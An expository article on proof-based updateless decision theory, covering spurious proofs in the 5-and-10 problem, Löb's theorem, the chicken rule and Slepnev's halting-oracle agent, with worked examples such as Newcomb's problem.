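# Why proof-based updateless decision theory needs a halting oracle, and what bounded proof search can do instead

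## An agent that chooses by proving statements about itself

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice for agents that are part of the world they act on, where other parts of that world may predict or copy their decisions. Proof-based UDT formulates it in mathematical logic. The agent is a program with access to its own source code and its world's. It searches for formal proofs of statements of the form "if I take this action, this utility results", and takes the action with the highest utility it has proved. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov developed the idea from 2010 onwards, mostly in posts on the forum LessWrong.

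### From beliefs to proofs

Wei Dai proposed the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai's agent is a program that takes a string of memories and sensory data and returns another string, its decision. The physical universe is a second program, which runs the agent as a subroutine. To compare possible outputs, the agent works out how the universe program would run if the agent returned each one. It may be unsure which universe program is the real one, so it gives each candidate a weight and picks the output with the highest weighted sum of utilities. The weights stay the same whatever the agent observes, which is why the theory is called "updateless".

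One of Dai's examples, counterfactual mugging, shows the difference this makes. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for 100 dollars. On tails, it pays the agent 10,000 dollars if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that starts with 100 dollars and would pay ends with 0 on heads and 10,100 on tails, an average of 5,050. An agent that would refuse keeps 100 either way. An agent that discards the tails universe after seeing heads compares 0 with 100 and refuses, while one that keeps fixed weights on both universes compares 5,050 with 100 and pays.

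Dai's agent relied on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" for its beliefs about what follows from each output, but Dai did not say how the subroutine would work. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, replaced it with formal proof and reduced the problem to its simplest case, a single known, deterministic universe with no observations to update on. Even in this case, it is puzzling what "if I returned 2" could mean for a program that in fact returns 1 and, being deterministic, could return nothing else. *Embedded Agency* (2019) poses the same puzzle by contrasting an agent outside its environment, who can act on it and see what happens, with an agent that is part of the universe it acts on. It is unclear what "choosing" means for the second agent.

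Slepnev wanted a definition more than a usable algorithm, and he conceded in the discussion of his post that the whole construction was impractical. A theory of choice should specify which decision is optimal. That requires comparing the action taken with the actions not taken, which are logically impossible in a deterministic world.

### The agent's copy of its own code

The agent is a program A and the universe is a program U. Neither takes any input. A returns an action, written A(). U contains A, runs it one or more times, and returns a utility, written U(). A has the source code of both programs.

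It may seem that no program can contain its own full text, because the copy would have to include a copy of itself, and so on without end. Programmers get round this with a trick called quining, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The program stores a template of its whole text with one gap in it, together with an instruction to fill the gap with the template itself in quotation marks. The filled template is then the exact text of the program. Two lines of the language Python are enough:

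```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores the template, in which `%r` marks the gap, and the expression `s % s` fills the gap with the template itself. This program only prints its own source code, but an agent would keep the text in memory and reason about it. The template can also include the rest of U, so A can rebuild the source code of U in the same way.

### Two universes

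In Newcomb's problem, a standard test case in decision theory, an agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds 1,000. An opaque box holds 1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. The agent may take the opaque box alone (action 1) or both boxes (action 2). Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, wrote the problem as a short program, which amounts to this:

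```
def U():
    opaque = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
    clear = 1000
    return opaque if A() == 1 else opaque + clear
```

The first call to A is the prediction and the second is the choice. Both calls run the same program without input, so they return the same value and the predictor is always right.

An action-utility statement is a sentence of the form "A()=a implies U()=u"; the early posts speak of "moral arguments". Newcomb's problem yields two of them:

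- A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000
- A()=2 implies U()=1,000

To prove the first, assume A()=1. Then the first line sets `opaque` to 1,000,000, and the last line returns it. To prove the second, assume A()=2. Then `opaque` is 0, and the last line returns 0 + 1,000. Both proofs use only the code of U and the fact that 1 and 2 are different numbers, and neither uses A's code.

The other universe is simpler still. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, uses it to show how proof-based agents can go wrong. The agent chooses between 5 and 10 and receives what it chooses:

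```
def U():
    return 5 if A() == 5 else 10
```

Here the statements are "A()=5 implies U()=5" and "A()=10 implies U()=10", and again both follow directly from the code of U. An agent that acts on them takes 10, just as an agent that acts on the two statements for Newcomb's problem takes only the opaque box.

One could reach the same answers without any proofs by replacing each call to A with a constant, running U once for each constant, and keeping the best. Slepnev granted that the proof search adds little for universes like these two. It is more useful when the connection between A and U is less visible. *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) considers a Newcomb universe in which the predictor runs a program B that looks nothing like A but always returns the same value. Replacing only the visible call to A leaves the prediction unchanged, so taking both boxes seems to gain 1,000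 whatever the prediction was. An agent that can prove A()=B() derives the same two action-utility statements as before and takes one box. Proving A()=B() does require examining A's code. Nesov concludes that the problem should not specify at which points the agent influences the universe. U is a constant program, one without parameters, and the agent has to infer from the code how U's output depends on its own.

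In these statements, as in elementary logic, "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. So when A returns 1 in Newcomb's problem, A()=2 is false, which makes both "A()=2 implies U()=1,000" and "A()=2 implies U()=7" true. The agent makes the first half of the statement it acts on true by acting, so if that statement is true, the agent gets the utility it expected. This guarantee does not extend to its estimates for the actions it rejects.

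For this reason, giving the agent true statements would not be enough. Suppose that in the second universe A relies on "A()=5 implies U()=5" and "A()=10 implies U()=0". It takes 5, and both statements are true, but the second is true only because A did not take 10. A commenter under Slepnev's 2010 post made this point with a similar example. Proof-based UDT also requires the agent to prove the statements it relies on. Even that can fail, because a proof can be spurious, meaning that it validly proves an action-utility statement that is true only because the agent does not take the action.

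### What a formal system can prove

A formal system has a precise language, a set of axioms and a set of rules of inference. A mechanical procedure can check whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. A proof is a finite sequence of sentences, each of them an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier ones. A program can therefore check any proof, and it can also list all the proofs of the system, one after another.

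Let S be the system in which A's proofs are written. S is usually Peano arithmetic (PA), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* describes as the standard first-order system of arithmetic. PA has a few axioms about zero, successor (the next number), addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and n+1 has it whenever n does, then every natural number has it. PA has one induction axiom for each property that its language can express.

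PA is about numbers, but a program can be coded as a number. In the 1930s, Alan Turing assigned a "description number" to each of his abstract computing machines, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* works through the procedure in detail. A complete record of a program's run can also be coded as a number. So for an ordinary program A, the sentence "A()=1" becomes the arithmetical claim that some number codes a run of A that ends with the output 1.

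If an ordinary program halts with a given output, S proves that it does, because the record of the run is finite and S can verify each step by calculation alone. There is no such guarantee for programs that run forever, because no finite record shows that a program will never stop. S proves that some of these programs never halt, but it can't prove this for all of them.

By this guarantee, if A is an ordinary program that returns 1, then S proves A()=1. S therefore also proves A()≠2 and, for every u, "A()=2 implies U()=u". Slepnev observed that in a computable universe, such vacuously true statements about untaken actions are also provable. They can mislead the agent, depending on which proofs it finds before it acts.

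S is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. S is sound if everything it proves is true. A sound system is consistent, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true. But a consistent system can prove falsehoods, as we will see in an example that uses Gödel's second theorem.

S can also express facts about its own proofs. Sentences and proofs have code numbers, and checking a proof is mechanical, so there is a formula of arithmetic for "x is the code of a proof of the sentence with code y". Adding "there is an x such that" to the front of this formula gives the provability predicate, usually written as a box, so □P means "P is provable in S". If S proves P, then S also proves □P, because a proof, like the run of a program, is a finite object that S can check.

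Two theorems limit what S can prove with this predicate. Write ⊥ for a plain contradiction such as 0=1.

**Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.** If S is consistent and contains elementary arithmetic, S does not prove ¬□⊥, the sentence that expresses its own consistency.

Suppose PA is consistent, and add to it the axiom "PA proves 0=1". The new system is still consistent, because a contradiction in it would give a proof in PA that PA is consistent. But the new axiom is false, so the system is unsound. It proves that a program searching for a proof of 0=1 in PA halts, when that program actually runs forever.

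The theorem implies that a consistent system S can never prove that a sentence is unprovable in S, which directly affects proof-searching agents. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so if even one sentence is unprovable in S, then S is consistent. S can carry out this argument itself, so if it proved "P is not provable in S" for any sentence P, it would also prove its own consistency, which the theorem rules out for a consistent S. S can still prove that a sentence is provable when a proof exists, by exhibiting that proof.

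**Löb's theorem.** If S proves "□P implies P", then S proves P.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, PA proves "if P is provable, then P" only when it already proves P. This is surprising because one would expect S to prove the implication for every P, since it means only that S can be trusted about P. Gödel's theorem is the special case of this result in which P is ⊥, because "□⊥ implies ⊥" is equivalent to ¬□⊥.

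Löb's theorem can determine what a program does when it searches for proofs about itself. Take a program H that goes through the proofs of S one by one and returns 1 as soon as it finds a proof of "H()=1". H's code can be described in S, so S proves that if "H()=1" is provable, H will find a proof and return 1. This is the premise of Löb's theorem with "H()=1" for P, so S proves H()=1. H therefore finds a proof and returns 1 rather than searching forever.

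### The halting problem and the halting oracle

The halting problem is the task of determining, for any program, whether it will ever stop. Running the program is not enough, because a program that has not stopped after a billion steps may stop at the next one. No program solves the problem for all programs, a result that goes back to Turing's 1936 work.

A halting oracle is an imagined device that, given the text of any ordinary program, correctly determines in a single step whether the program ever stops. Turing (1938) introduced the idea of an oracle in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, and said of its nature only that it "cannot be a machine". His oracle was more powerful than a halting oracle because it could determine, for instance, whether a given simple computable function takes the value zero infinitely often.

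Slepnev's agent uses the halting oracle only to learn whether S proves a given sentence P. The agent writes a small program that lists the proofs of S and halts when it reaches a proof of P, and then asks the oracle whether the program halts. The halting oracle thus serves as a provability oracle. It answers "yes" if S proves P and "no" if S does not, but S can never prove that a "no" is correct.

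Soundness and consistency must be distinguished when an agent consults the oracle, because it is no longer an ordinary program. Suppose A returns 1 although S proves A()≠1. If A is an ordinary program, S can verify the run and so also proves A()=1, which makes S inconsistent. If A has relied on a "no" from the oracle, S cannot in general verify the run, so S may be consistent but unsound, having proved a false statement about A. Slepnev's 2011 post originally had "inconsistent" here, and he changed it to "unsound" after a reader noticed the mistake.

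The agent in that post depends on such answers. It first checks whether S proves that the agent will not take some action. If there is such a proof, the chicken rule applies. Otherwise, the agent compares the utilities that S proves for each action. An ordinary program can search for the proof and will eventually find it if it exists. If no proof exists, the search never ends and the program never learns that there is nothing to find, so it never reaches the comparison.

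## How a valid proof can lead the agent to the worse action

In the earlier universe, A chooses between 5 and 10 and receives what it chooses. Suppose A goes through the proofs of S one by one, keeps the first action-utility statement it finds for each action, and takes the action with the higher utility. If it finds a proof of the spurious statement "A()=10 implies U()=0" before a proof of "A()=10 implies U()=10", it compares 5 with 0 and takes 5. The spurious statement is then true because A does not take 10, so S has proved nothing false, but A receives 5 when it could have received 10.

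Slepnev (2012), posting as cousin_it in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT. Benson-Tilsen calls this problem "the 5-and-10 problem" or "the problem of spurious counterfactuals". A counterfactual is a claim about what would follow from something that does not happen. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) uses the same example to show why an agent has difficulty reasoning about actions it does not take.

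If A is an ordinary program that returns 5, a spurious proof exists, because S can prove A()≠10 by tracing A's run. This proof is harmless because it has to record the whole run, including A's search for proofs, and so is too long for A to find before it acts, as Slepnev explained in the discussion of another post from March 2012, *A model of UDT without proof limits*. A spurious proof can mislead A only if it reaches A()≠10 by a shorter route, which Löb's theorem can provide.

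### The Löb argument for taking 5

Benson-Tilsen presents the argument using PA as the formal system. PA proves each line below if the two lines marked with an asterisk hold for the agent.

1. A()=5 implies U()=5. This follows from U's code.
2. □(A()=5 implies U()=5). PA can check the proof of line 1.
3. (*) A's search finds the proof of "A()=5 implies U()=5".
4. □(A()=5) implies □(A()=5). This is trivial, and introduces the assumption that PA proves A()=5.
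5. □(A()=5) implies □(A()≠10). A returns only one value.
6. □(A()=5) implies □(A()=10 implies U()=0). A false premise implies anything.
7. (*) If □(A()=5), A's search finds the proof of "A()=10 implies U()=0".
8. □(A()=5) implies A()=5. A compares 5 with 0 and takes 5.
9. A()=5. This follows from line 8 by Löb's theorem.

If PA is sound, A really does take 5. Löb's theorem has removed the assumption that PA proves A()=5.

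The steps marked with an asterisk cannot hold for every agent. If they did, the same argument would work with 5 and 10 exchanged. Assuming □(A()=10), PA would prove A()≠5 and therefore "A()=5 implies U()=0". A would find that proof and take 10, so A()=10 would follow by Löb's theorem. PA would then prove both A()=5 and A()=10, which is a contradiction.

Both of these steps infer from the existence of a proof that A finds it and relies on it. PA always proves the natural statement "A()=10 implies U()=10", so if it also proves the spurious one, A uses whichever it finds first. To conclude that A relies on the spurious statement, PA must prove that any proof of it comes before every proof that assigns action 10 a different utility. PA must likewise prove that the natural statement about action 5 comes before any rival. PA cannot rule out the rivals altogether, because that would require proving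 that some sentence is unprovable, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem forbids. Without information about the order of the proofs, PA cannot derive "□(A()=5) implies A()=5", so Löb's theorem does not apply.

A's choice can depend on the order in which it searches for proofs. Suppose A asks a provability oracle about one utility at a time and stops at the first "yes" for each action. It asks about utility 5 first for action 5, and about utility 0 first for action 10. With an oracle, A finds a proof for the first utility it checks for each action exactly when one exists. So PA can prove that A always assigns utility 5 to action 5, and that A assigns utility 0 to action 10 if PA proves A()=5. The argument therefore goes through, and A takes 5. The mirror-image argument for 10 fails because A has already assigned utility 5 to action 5 and never asks whether it yields 0. If A had asked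 about utility 10 first for action 10, it would have taken 10. A theorem by Benson-Tilsen predicts such an agent's choice from its search order.

In the discussion of *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev had given the general reason why an agent has trouble predicting itself. To prove that it will make a particular choice, the agent must also prove that it will not find a proof that another choice yields more utility. For an agent that considers every proof it can find, this amounts to assuming that its own proof system is consistent. An agent that stops at the first proof avoids this obstacle if the search order is known, because PA only has to prove that any competing proof would come later in the search.

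A later forum post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, raises a similar objection to informal versions of the argument, which use "the agent proves P" to mean both "P is provable in the theory" and "the agent's own search finds a proof of P". The objection is sound when the search is unspecified. The post concedes that the argument works for an agent built to look for one particular spurious sentence and to act only on that. But it doubts that the result is still interesting, since such an agent no longer looks for the best action.

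### A searcher that finds only the spurious proof

Slepnev's example from March 2012 partly answers that doubt. Nesov and a commenter called orthonormal had asked for a formal version of Fallenstein's point, and Slepnev provided one by dividing the work between two programs. The agent A receives a proof and checks it, and would accept a valid proof in favour of any action. A separate program Q supplies the proof. In outline, the programs are:

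```
def U():
    return 5 if A(Q()) == 1 else 10

def A(proof):
    a = action_proved_best(proof)
    return own_choice() if a is None else a

def Q():
    for proof in proofs_of_S():
        if conclusion(proof) == X:
            return proof
```

Action 1 yields 5 and action 2 yields 10. The function `action_proved_best` checks whether its input is a valid proof of a sentence of this form, for some action a and utility u:

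- A(Q())=a implies U()=u, and A(Q())≠a implies U()≤u.

If so, it returns a, and A takes that action. Otherwise A decides in some other way, which does not matter here. The rule seems prudent because A follows outside advice only when it comes with a valid proof that a yields u and that every other action yields at most u.

Slepnev first tried to give A a fixed proof P about the value of A(P), without using Q. That is impossible because P would have to contain its own full text plus the rest of the proof, which would make it longer than itself. The expression A(Q()) avoids this because it contains the text of Q, which is short no matter how long a proof Q returns.

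Q searches for a proof of one sentence, X:

- A(Q())=1 implies U()=5, and A(Q())≠1 implies U()≤5.

Quining lets X and Q refer to each other. If A takes action 1, X is true, because U returns 5 and the second half of X has a false premise. If A takes action 2, X is false, because U returns 10, which is more than 5. So A can make X true by acting on it.

Suppose S proves X. Q searches all the proofs of S, so it finds a proof of X and returns it. A checks the proof, finds it valid and takes action 1, which makes X true. This reasoning uses only the code of the three programs, so S can prove "□X implies X". By Löb's theorem, S proves X. So Q does find a proof, A takes action 1, and U returns 5.

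This can happen even if S is sound, because X is true and has a valid proof. S also proves the counterpart of X for action 2, "A(Q())=2 implies U()=10, and A(Q())≠2 implies U()≤10", because U never returns more than 10. If Q had returned that proof, A would have taken action 2. So for each action, S proves a true sentence that seems to show that the action is best.

The construction also closes the gap in the Löb argument. Q stops only when it finds a proof of X, so if one exists, Q will find it, whatever order it searches in. Nesov argued in the comments that Q is dangerous because it accepts only a spurious argument and the agent then acts on what it finds. An ordinary search would also accept the natural proof. Q still halts despite rejecting natural proofs, because Löb's theorem guarantees that the spurious proof exists.

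Slepnev concluded that a UDT agent cannot rely on just any source of valid proofs, because valid arguments can make it choose arbitrary actions. Dai's unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine" could therefore be free of error and still lead the agent to a bad choice. The agent needs some guarantee about which valid proofs it will receive.

Q is a malicious part of the agent, so the example doesn't show whether a universe alone could mislead an agent without such a part. Orthonormal asked whether this could happen to an agent that goes through proofs in order of length and acts on the first one that certifies an action. Slepnev did not know. A commenter called gRR proposed a universe that searches for a proof of the spurious sentence, up to some very large length. If it finds one, it returns 5 for action 1 and 0 for anything else. The sentence is then provable by Löb's theorem, and the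 agent takes action 1. But gRR noticed that this universe finds the proof whichever agent it contains, so no agent could get 10 there and action 1 was the best choice. Slepnev objected to steps in gRR's other attempts, and the discussion did not settle the question.

### Spurious proofs by accident

Slepnev warned that a proof searcher can behave badly even if no adversary designed it. Suppose the branch of U that returns 10 runs a long, complicated computation before returning. The natural proof that action 2 is best then has to establish how that computation ends, so it becomes longer. The spurious proof for action 1 stays about the same length, because it shows that A takes action 1, and this doesn't depend on what the other branch returns.

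With enough computation in that branch, the spurious proof becomes much shorter than the natural one. To save time, a programmer might then make the searcher look first at actions that are likely to have short proofs, which Slepnev called an "innocuous design decision". This searcher would start with action 1, as Q does, and could find the spurious proof even though nobody intended it to. An agent that reads every proof up to a fixed length before choosing has a related weakness, because the natural proof may exceed the limit.

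Slepnev also considered a variant in which the long computation returns 0 instead of 10. Action 1 is now better, and the agent may take it because of the same spurious proof, without having established anything about the other branch. Good results on a set of test problems are therefore weak evidence that an agent reasons correctly about the actions it rejects.

### Avoiding the comparison

One way to avoid this problem is to stop comparing actions. *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) contrasts Slepnev's agent with a design by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, in which an agent takes an action only after proving that the action achieves a fixed goal. Suppose the goal is a utility of at least 7. If the agent took 5 because it had proved "A()=5 implies U()≥7", the premise would be true and the conclusion false, which is impossible if S is sound.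 The agent relies only on a statement about the action it takes, so that statement cannot be true merely because its premise is false.

The drawback is that someone has to choose the threshold. An agent that accepts anything above 4 may take 5 simply because 5 exceeds the threshold. Fallenstein also considers an agent with a fallback action, which it abandons only if it proves within a time limit that another action is better. This seems more realistic than searching for the best possible action, but it again requires the agent to compare actions. With 10 as the fallback, the agent can prove "A()=5 implies U()=5" and "A()=10 implies U()=1" and switch to 5. The switch makes the statement about 10 vacuously true, just as before, and Fallenstein notes that Slepnev's construction is easy to adapt to this agent.

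### Rewriting the universe as a function of the action

If the trouble comes from A's reasoning about its own code, hiding that code seems a natural fix. A commenter on *A model of UDT without proof limits* suggested replacing U, which has no input, with a function U′ that takes the agent as its input. The agent could then evaluate U′ for each possible choice without proving anything about itself. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this gives correct evaluations when the universe depends only on the agent's output.

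Slepnev replied that one can rewrite U in many ways. One possible U′ ignores its input and repeats the code of U. It always agrees with U about what actually happens, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer any action. U may also contain a disguised copy of A, like program B in Nesov's Newcomb universe. If the rewriting replaces only the exact copy, the agent treats the disguised one as independent of its own choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Such an agent would defect against its own equivalent in this game.

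Asking the agent to find a suitable U′ by proof does not help either, because the search can go wrong in the same way. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the agent looks for any function U′ for which S proves U()=U′(A()), and first finds the constant function 1,000. Under this function, both actions are equally good. If the agent then takes both boxes, U returns 1,000, so the function was correct.

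In a comment on Slepnev's example, Dmytry similarly proposed treating the agent's output as an unknown, x, and solving for the best x as in algebra. Dmytry argued that the description of Newcomb's problem already states that the predictor predicts *you*, so we know where x belongs. That is true of textbook problems, but not of universes like Nesov's, which contain disguised copies of the agent. Benson-Tilsen keeps the harder formulation because the aim is to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction.

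### Adding a small chance of a random action

Dmytry also suggested making the agent slightly unreliable. If A takes every action with at least a small probability, S cannot prove that A does not take 10, and the spurious proofs disappear. The sentence "A()=10" then has no fixed truth value, but Slepnev thought this was easy to fix by having the agent compare the average utility given each action instead of looking for implications.

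He saw a more serious problem with the copies. Suppose that the two runs of A in Newcomb's problem use independent random sources, and that each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning the action A did not settle on. If A has settled on both boxes, the prediction will usually be two boxes even when the other run happens to choose the opaque box alone. The opaque box is full only once in 1,000 times, so taking it alone yields 1,000 on average, while taking both boxes yields 2,000. If A has settled on the opaque box alone, taking it alone yields 999,000 on average, and taking both yields 1,000,000. Taking both boxes looks better by 1,000 in either case. The agent therefore behaves much as causal decision theory recommends, treating the prediction as a fact that its choice cannot influence, and ends up with about 2,000 instead of about a million.

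If both runs share a single random source, they deviate together, and taking only the opaque box comes out better on average. But whoever writes the problem must connect every copy of the agent to that source, which amounts to telling the agent where its copies are.

Dmytry answered that any real agent has some independent randomness in its output, so a theory that cannot handle this is of little use. Slepnev replied that proof-based agents can handle random worlds, because their algorithm's output is still a logical fact that correlates with many physical facts. He objected to relying on randomness alone to remove spurious proofs. The idea survived in research on agents that assign probabilities to mathematical sentences. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* presents occasional random exploration as the counterpart of the chicken rule used by proof-based agents.

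### Preferring the shortest proof

The remaining proposal keeps the agent as it is and has it trust the action-utility statement with the shortest proof. In simple universes the natural proof takes only a few steps from U's code, while the obvious spurious proof has to trace A's entire run. Nesov thought that proof length captures part of what makes an argument natural, but he also saw that the two lengths may be close. If one statement about an action has a proof of length L and a conflicting one has a proof of length L+10, the difference is too small to show that the first is genuine. Length also depends on details of the formal system that have nothing to do with the decision. In Slepnev's universe with the long computation, the wrong proof is much shorter, so the rule selects it.

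*A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes a universe in which the rule fails for a deeper reason. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, and action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "A()=1 implies U()=10", and otherwise takes action 2. Since PA is consistent, action 1 should be worth 10. Yet PA proves "A()=1 implies U()=0", by the following reasoning:

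- Assume A()=1. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves "A()=1 implies U()=10", so PA proves that statement.
- PA can verify that it has this proof, so it also proves A()=1, and therefore U()=10.
- U returns 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
- By Gödel's second theorem, PA is then inconsistent, and action 1 yields 0.

The same reasoning shows that if PA is consistent, it has no proof of "A()=1 implies U()=10". The agent takes action 2 and receives 5. Comparing proof lengths cannot help here, because the intuitively correct statement has no proof.

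*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to rescue the idea by adding the consistency of PA as an axiom before comparing proof lengths. With that axiom and the assumption A()=1, U()=10 follows from U's code in a few steps. A proof of U()=0 has to go through Gödel's theorem and is longer, so the shorter proof is again the natural one. The post only conjectures that this holds in general for agents and universes defined in terms of provability.

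Nesov wanted the agent to do more than measure the lengths of existing proofs. What A does affects what S can prove about A, so the agent's program can be written to keep it from finding spurious proofs. The chicken rule does this by having A take any action that S proves A will not take.

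## The agent with a halting oracle, and the proof that it chooses well

Nesov stated the chicken rule in April 2011: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." He and Slepnev were then studying ordinary programs, and wanted to know when an agent would find the intended action-utility statements before any spurious ones. Late that year, Slepnev described a thought experiment with an oracle, and Nesov pointed out that the rule gives a much cleaner result there. Slepnev published that result in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*.

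### The algorithm and its two lemmas

Both A and U may call a halting oracle. A uses it only to ask whether S proves a given sentence, and proceeds in three steps.

1. For each action a in turn, ask whether S proves A()≠a. If it does, return a at once.
2. For each action a, find a utility u such that S proves "A()=a implies U()=u". If some action has no such u, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest utility found in step 2.

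Step 1 is the chicken rule, named after the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In step 2, A can ask the oracle whether a search for any statement of the right form would halt, and run the search only if the answer is "yes", so it does not have to guess utilities one at a time.

In Newcomb's problem, action 1 takes the opaque box alone and action 2 takes both boxes.

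**Lemma 1.** S proves "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000" and "A()=2 implies U()=1,000".

*Proof.* S can carry out the earlier derivation of both statements from the code of U, without examining A.

**Lemma 2.** If S is sound, it proves no other utility for either action.

*Proof.* Suppose S also proves "A()=1 implies U()=42". Together with Lemma 1, this means that A()=1 implies 42=1,000,000. S refutes that equation, so S proves A()≠1. In step 1, A therefore finds at least one action that S proves A does not take, and A takes the first such action it checks. S has then proved the false statement that A does not take this action, which is impossible because S is sound. The argument is the same for any other wrong utility and for action 2.

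If S is sound, step 1 finds no proof, because A would make any sentence proved there false. Step 2 then finds a utility of 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2, so A returns 1. The statement "A()=2 implies U()=7" is still true, since A does not take action 2, but S cannot prove it. Each action has exactly one provable utility, so it no longer matters which proof the agent finds first.

A program that always returns 1 would do just as well in Newcomb's problem, as a reader of the post remarked. Slepnev's agent is more interesting because the same code works in many universes. The proof of Lemma 2 uses only one fact about Newcomb's problem, which is that S proves some utility for every action. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of A, for instance, S proves that cooperating yields the payoff for mutual cooperation and that defecting yields the payoff for mutual defection, so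 the agent cooperates. Scrambling the code of U doesn't change the agent's choice, provided that S can prove the scrambled program equivalent to the original.

### Why consistency is not enough

The proof of Lemma 2 ends with S proving a false statement, which does not by itself make S inconsistent. In the comments on the post, Slepnev and a commenter worked out how far the consistency of S alone would protect the agent.

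If S is consistent, the rule never triggers for the first action that A checks. Call this action a. From A's code, S can prove that if S proves A()≠a, then A()=a. Suppose S proves A()≠a. S can verify that proof, so S also proves A()=a, which makes S inconsistent. A consistent S therefore can't prove A()≠a.

For the second action, the argument breaks down. A reaches it only if S does not prove A()≠a, and a consistent S cannot prove that any sentence is unprovable in S. The earlier example of a consistent but unsound system shows what can go wrong. Let S be PA with the added axiom "PA proves 0=1". Every proof in PA is also a proof in S, so S proves that S is inconsistent. Suppose A faces Newcomb's problem with this S and checks action 1 first:

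- An inconsistent system proves everything, so S proves "S proves A()≠1".
- S infers from A's code that the chicken rule makes A return 1. So S proves A()=1, and hence A()≠2.
- S is in fact consistent, so it does not also prove A()≠1. A passes over action 1 and checks action 2.
- A finds that S proves A()≠2, and returns 2.

The agent takes both boxes and gets 1,000. If it had checked action 2 first, it would have taken the opaque box alone and got 1,000,000, but only by luck.

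The agent doesn't need S to be fully sound. With two actions, S only has to remain consistent when the axiom "S is consistent" is added. The extended system proves that A passes over the first action and reaches the second, b. If S proved A()≠b, the extended system would prove both that A returns b and that it does not. PA meets this condition because PA is sound, which makes the added axiom true.

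### Why S cannot follow the proof

Lemma 2 is the claim that certain sentences have no proof in S, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent S cannot prove it. The agent depends on this limit, because if S could prove the lemma and then derive A()=1, it would also prove A()≠2, and the chicken rule would make A take both boxes.

One commenter thought this made the post contradictory, because the post proves A()=1, so whatever system it reasons in should also prove A()≠2 and thereby become unsound. The replies pointed out that two systems are involved. A consults S, which may be PA. The proof about A assumes that PA is sound and uses a stronger system, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC does prove A()≠2, but A does not check for proofs in ZFC, so this does not affect its choice. If A did consult ZFC, a proof that A chooses well would have to assume that ZFC is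 sound instead.

### Why one level of oracle is enough

The sentences in steps 1 and 2 are about A, a program that calls an oracle. A halting oracle covers only ordinary programs, not those that call it, because such a program could use the oracle to check whether it will itself halt and then do the opposite. A reader therefore doubted that the construction made sense.

Slepnev replied that A uses the oracle only to check whether a search through the proofs of S halts, and this search is an ordinary program. It looks for a finite proof by comparing strings of symbols, so it works the same way whether the sentence to be proved is about prime numbers, ordinary programs or programs with oracles.

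S must still be able to express the sentence "A()=1". *From halting oracles to modal logic* observes that arithmetic can describe the output of an oracle program in much the same way as that of an ordinary one. The sentence only has to add that every oracle answer recorded in the run is correct. A "yes" is correct if some number codes a halting run of the program the oracle was asked about, and a "no" is correct if no number does. Both conditions are arithmetical, so S can express them even when it cannot prove them.

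S needs to prove very little about the oracle. Slepnev noted that for Newcomb's problem, it is enough for S to prove that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. This guarantees that the two calls to A agree. The proof would also work if S were given the full definition of the oracle.

Another reader proposed an agent that seemed to make any such oracle impossible. It picks two actions, a and b, then returns b if S proves A()=a, and returns a otherwise. If S is sound, S does not prove A()=a, so the agent returns a. The sentence A()=a is then true but unprovable in S, and the oracle's answer that S has no proof of it is correct.

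### The kind of optimality gained

Slepnev's agent takes an action if S proves it optimal, meaning that S proves a utility for every action and no other action has a higher one. The chicken rule makes this comparison well defined even though the universe is deterministic and contains the agent. Without the rule, S could prove several conflicting utilities for an action that A does not take, which would make the comparison useless. In Slepnev's words, the oracle puts determinism "just out of the formal system's reach". An earlier version of his agent searched only for proofs up to a fixed length, and he disliked that limit because nothing in the universe program determines what it should be.

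Nesov's *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012) traces the chicken rule to the proof that no program solves the halting problem. If a universal predictor could determine whether any given program halts, one could write a program that simulates the predictor's verdict on itself and does the opposite, so no such predictor can exist. An agent can use this "diagonal step" against a predictor that does exist if it can work out what the predictor would conclude. Here the predictor is S, the agent's own formal system. If S is sound, it cannot prove that the agent A will avoid an action, so the diagonal step prevents such predictions rather than making them false.

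Only unconditional predictions become unprovable in this way. S cannot prove A()=1, but it still proves "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000", and the agent needs only conditional statements like this. Similarly, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, S can prove that if one copy cooperates, the other does too, without proving that either will cooperate.

The guarantee covers only universes in which S proves a utility for every action. Slepnev thought that these universes roughly correspond to "fair" decision problems, in which the result depends only on the agent's action, but he admitted having no strong argument for this. A universe that rewards a particular algorithm, whatever action it returns, is unfair in this sense, and one can write such a universe to punish any decision theory. The guarantee also often fails to cover games between players with different programs, because some action has no provable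 utility. A reader suggested that the agent should count a missing utility as 0. Slepnev agreed that this would work but was reluctant to call the result optimal.

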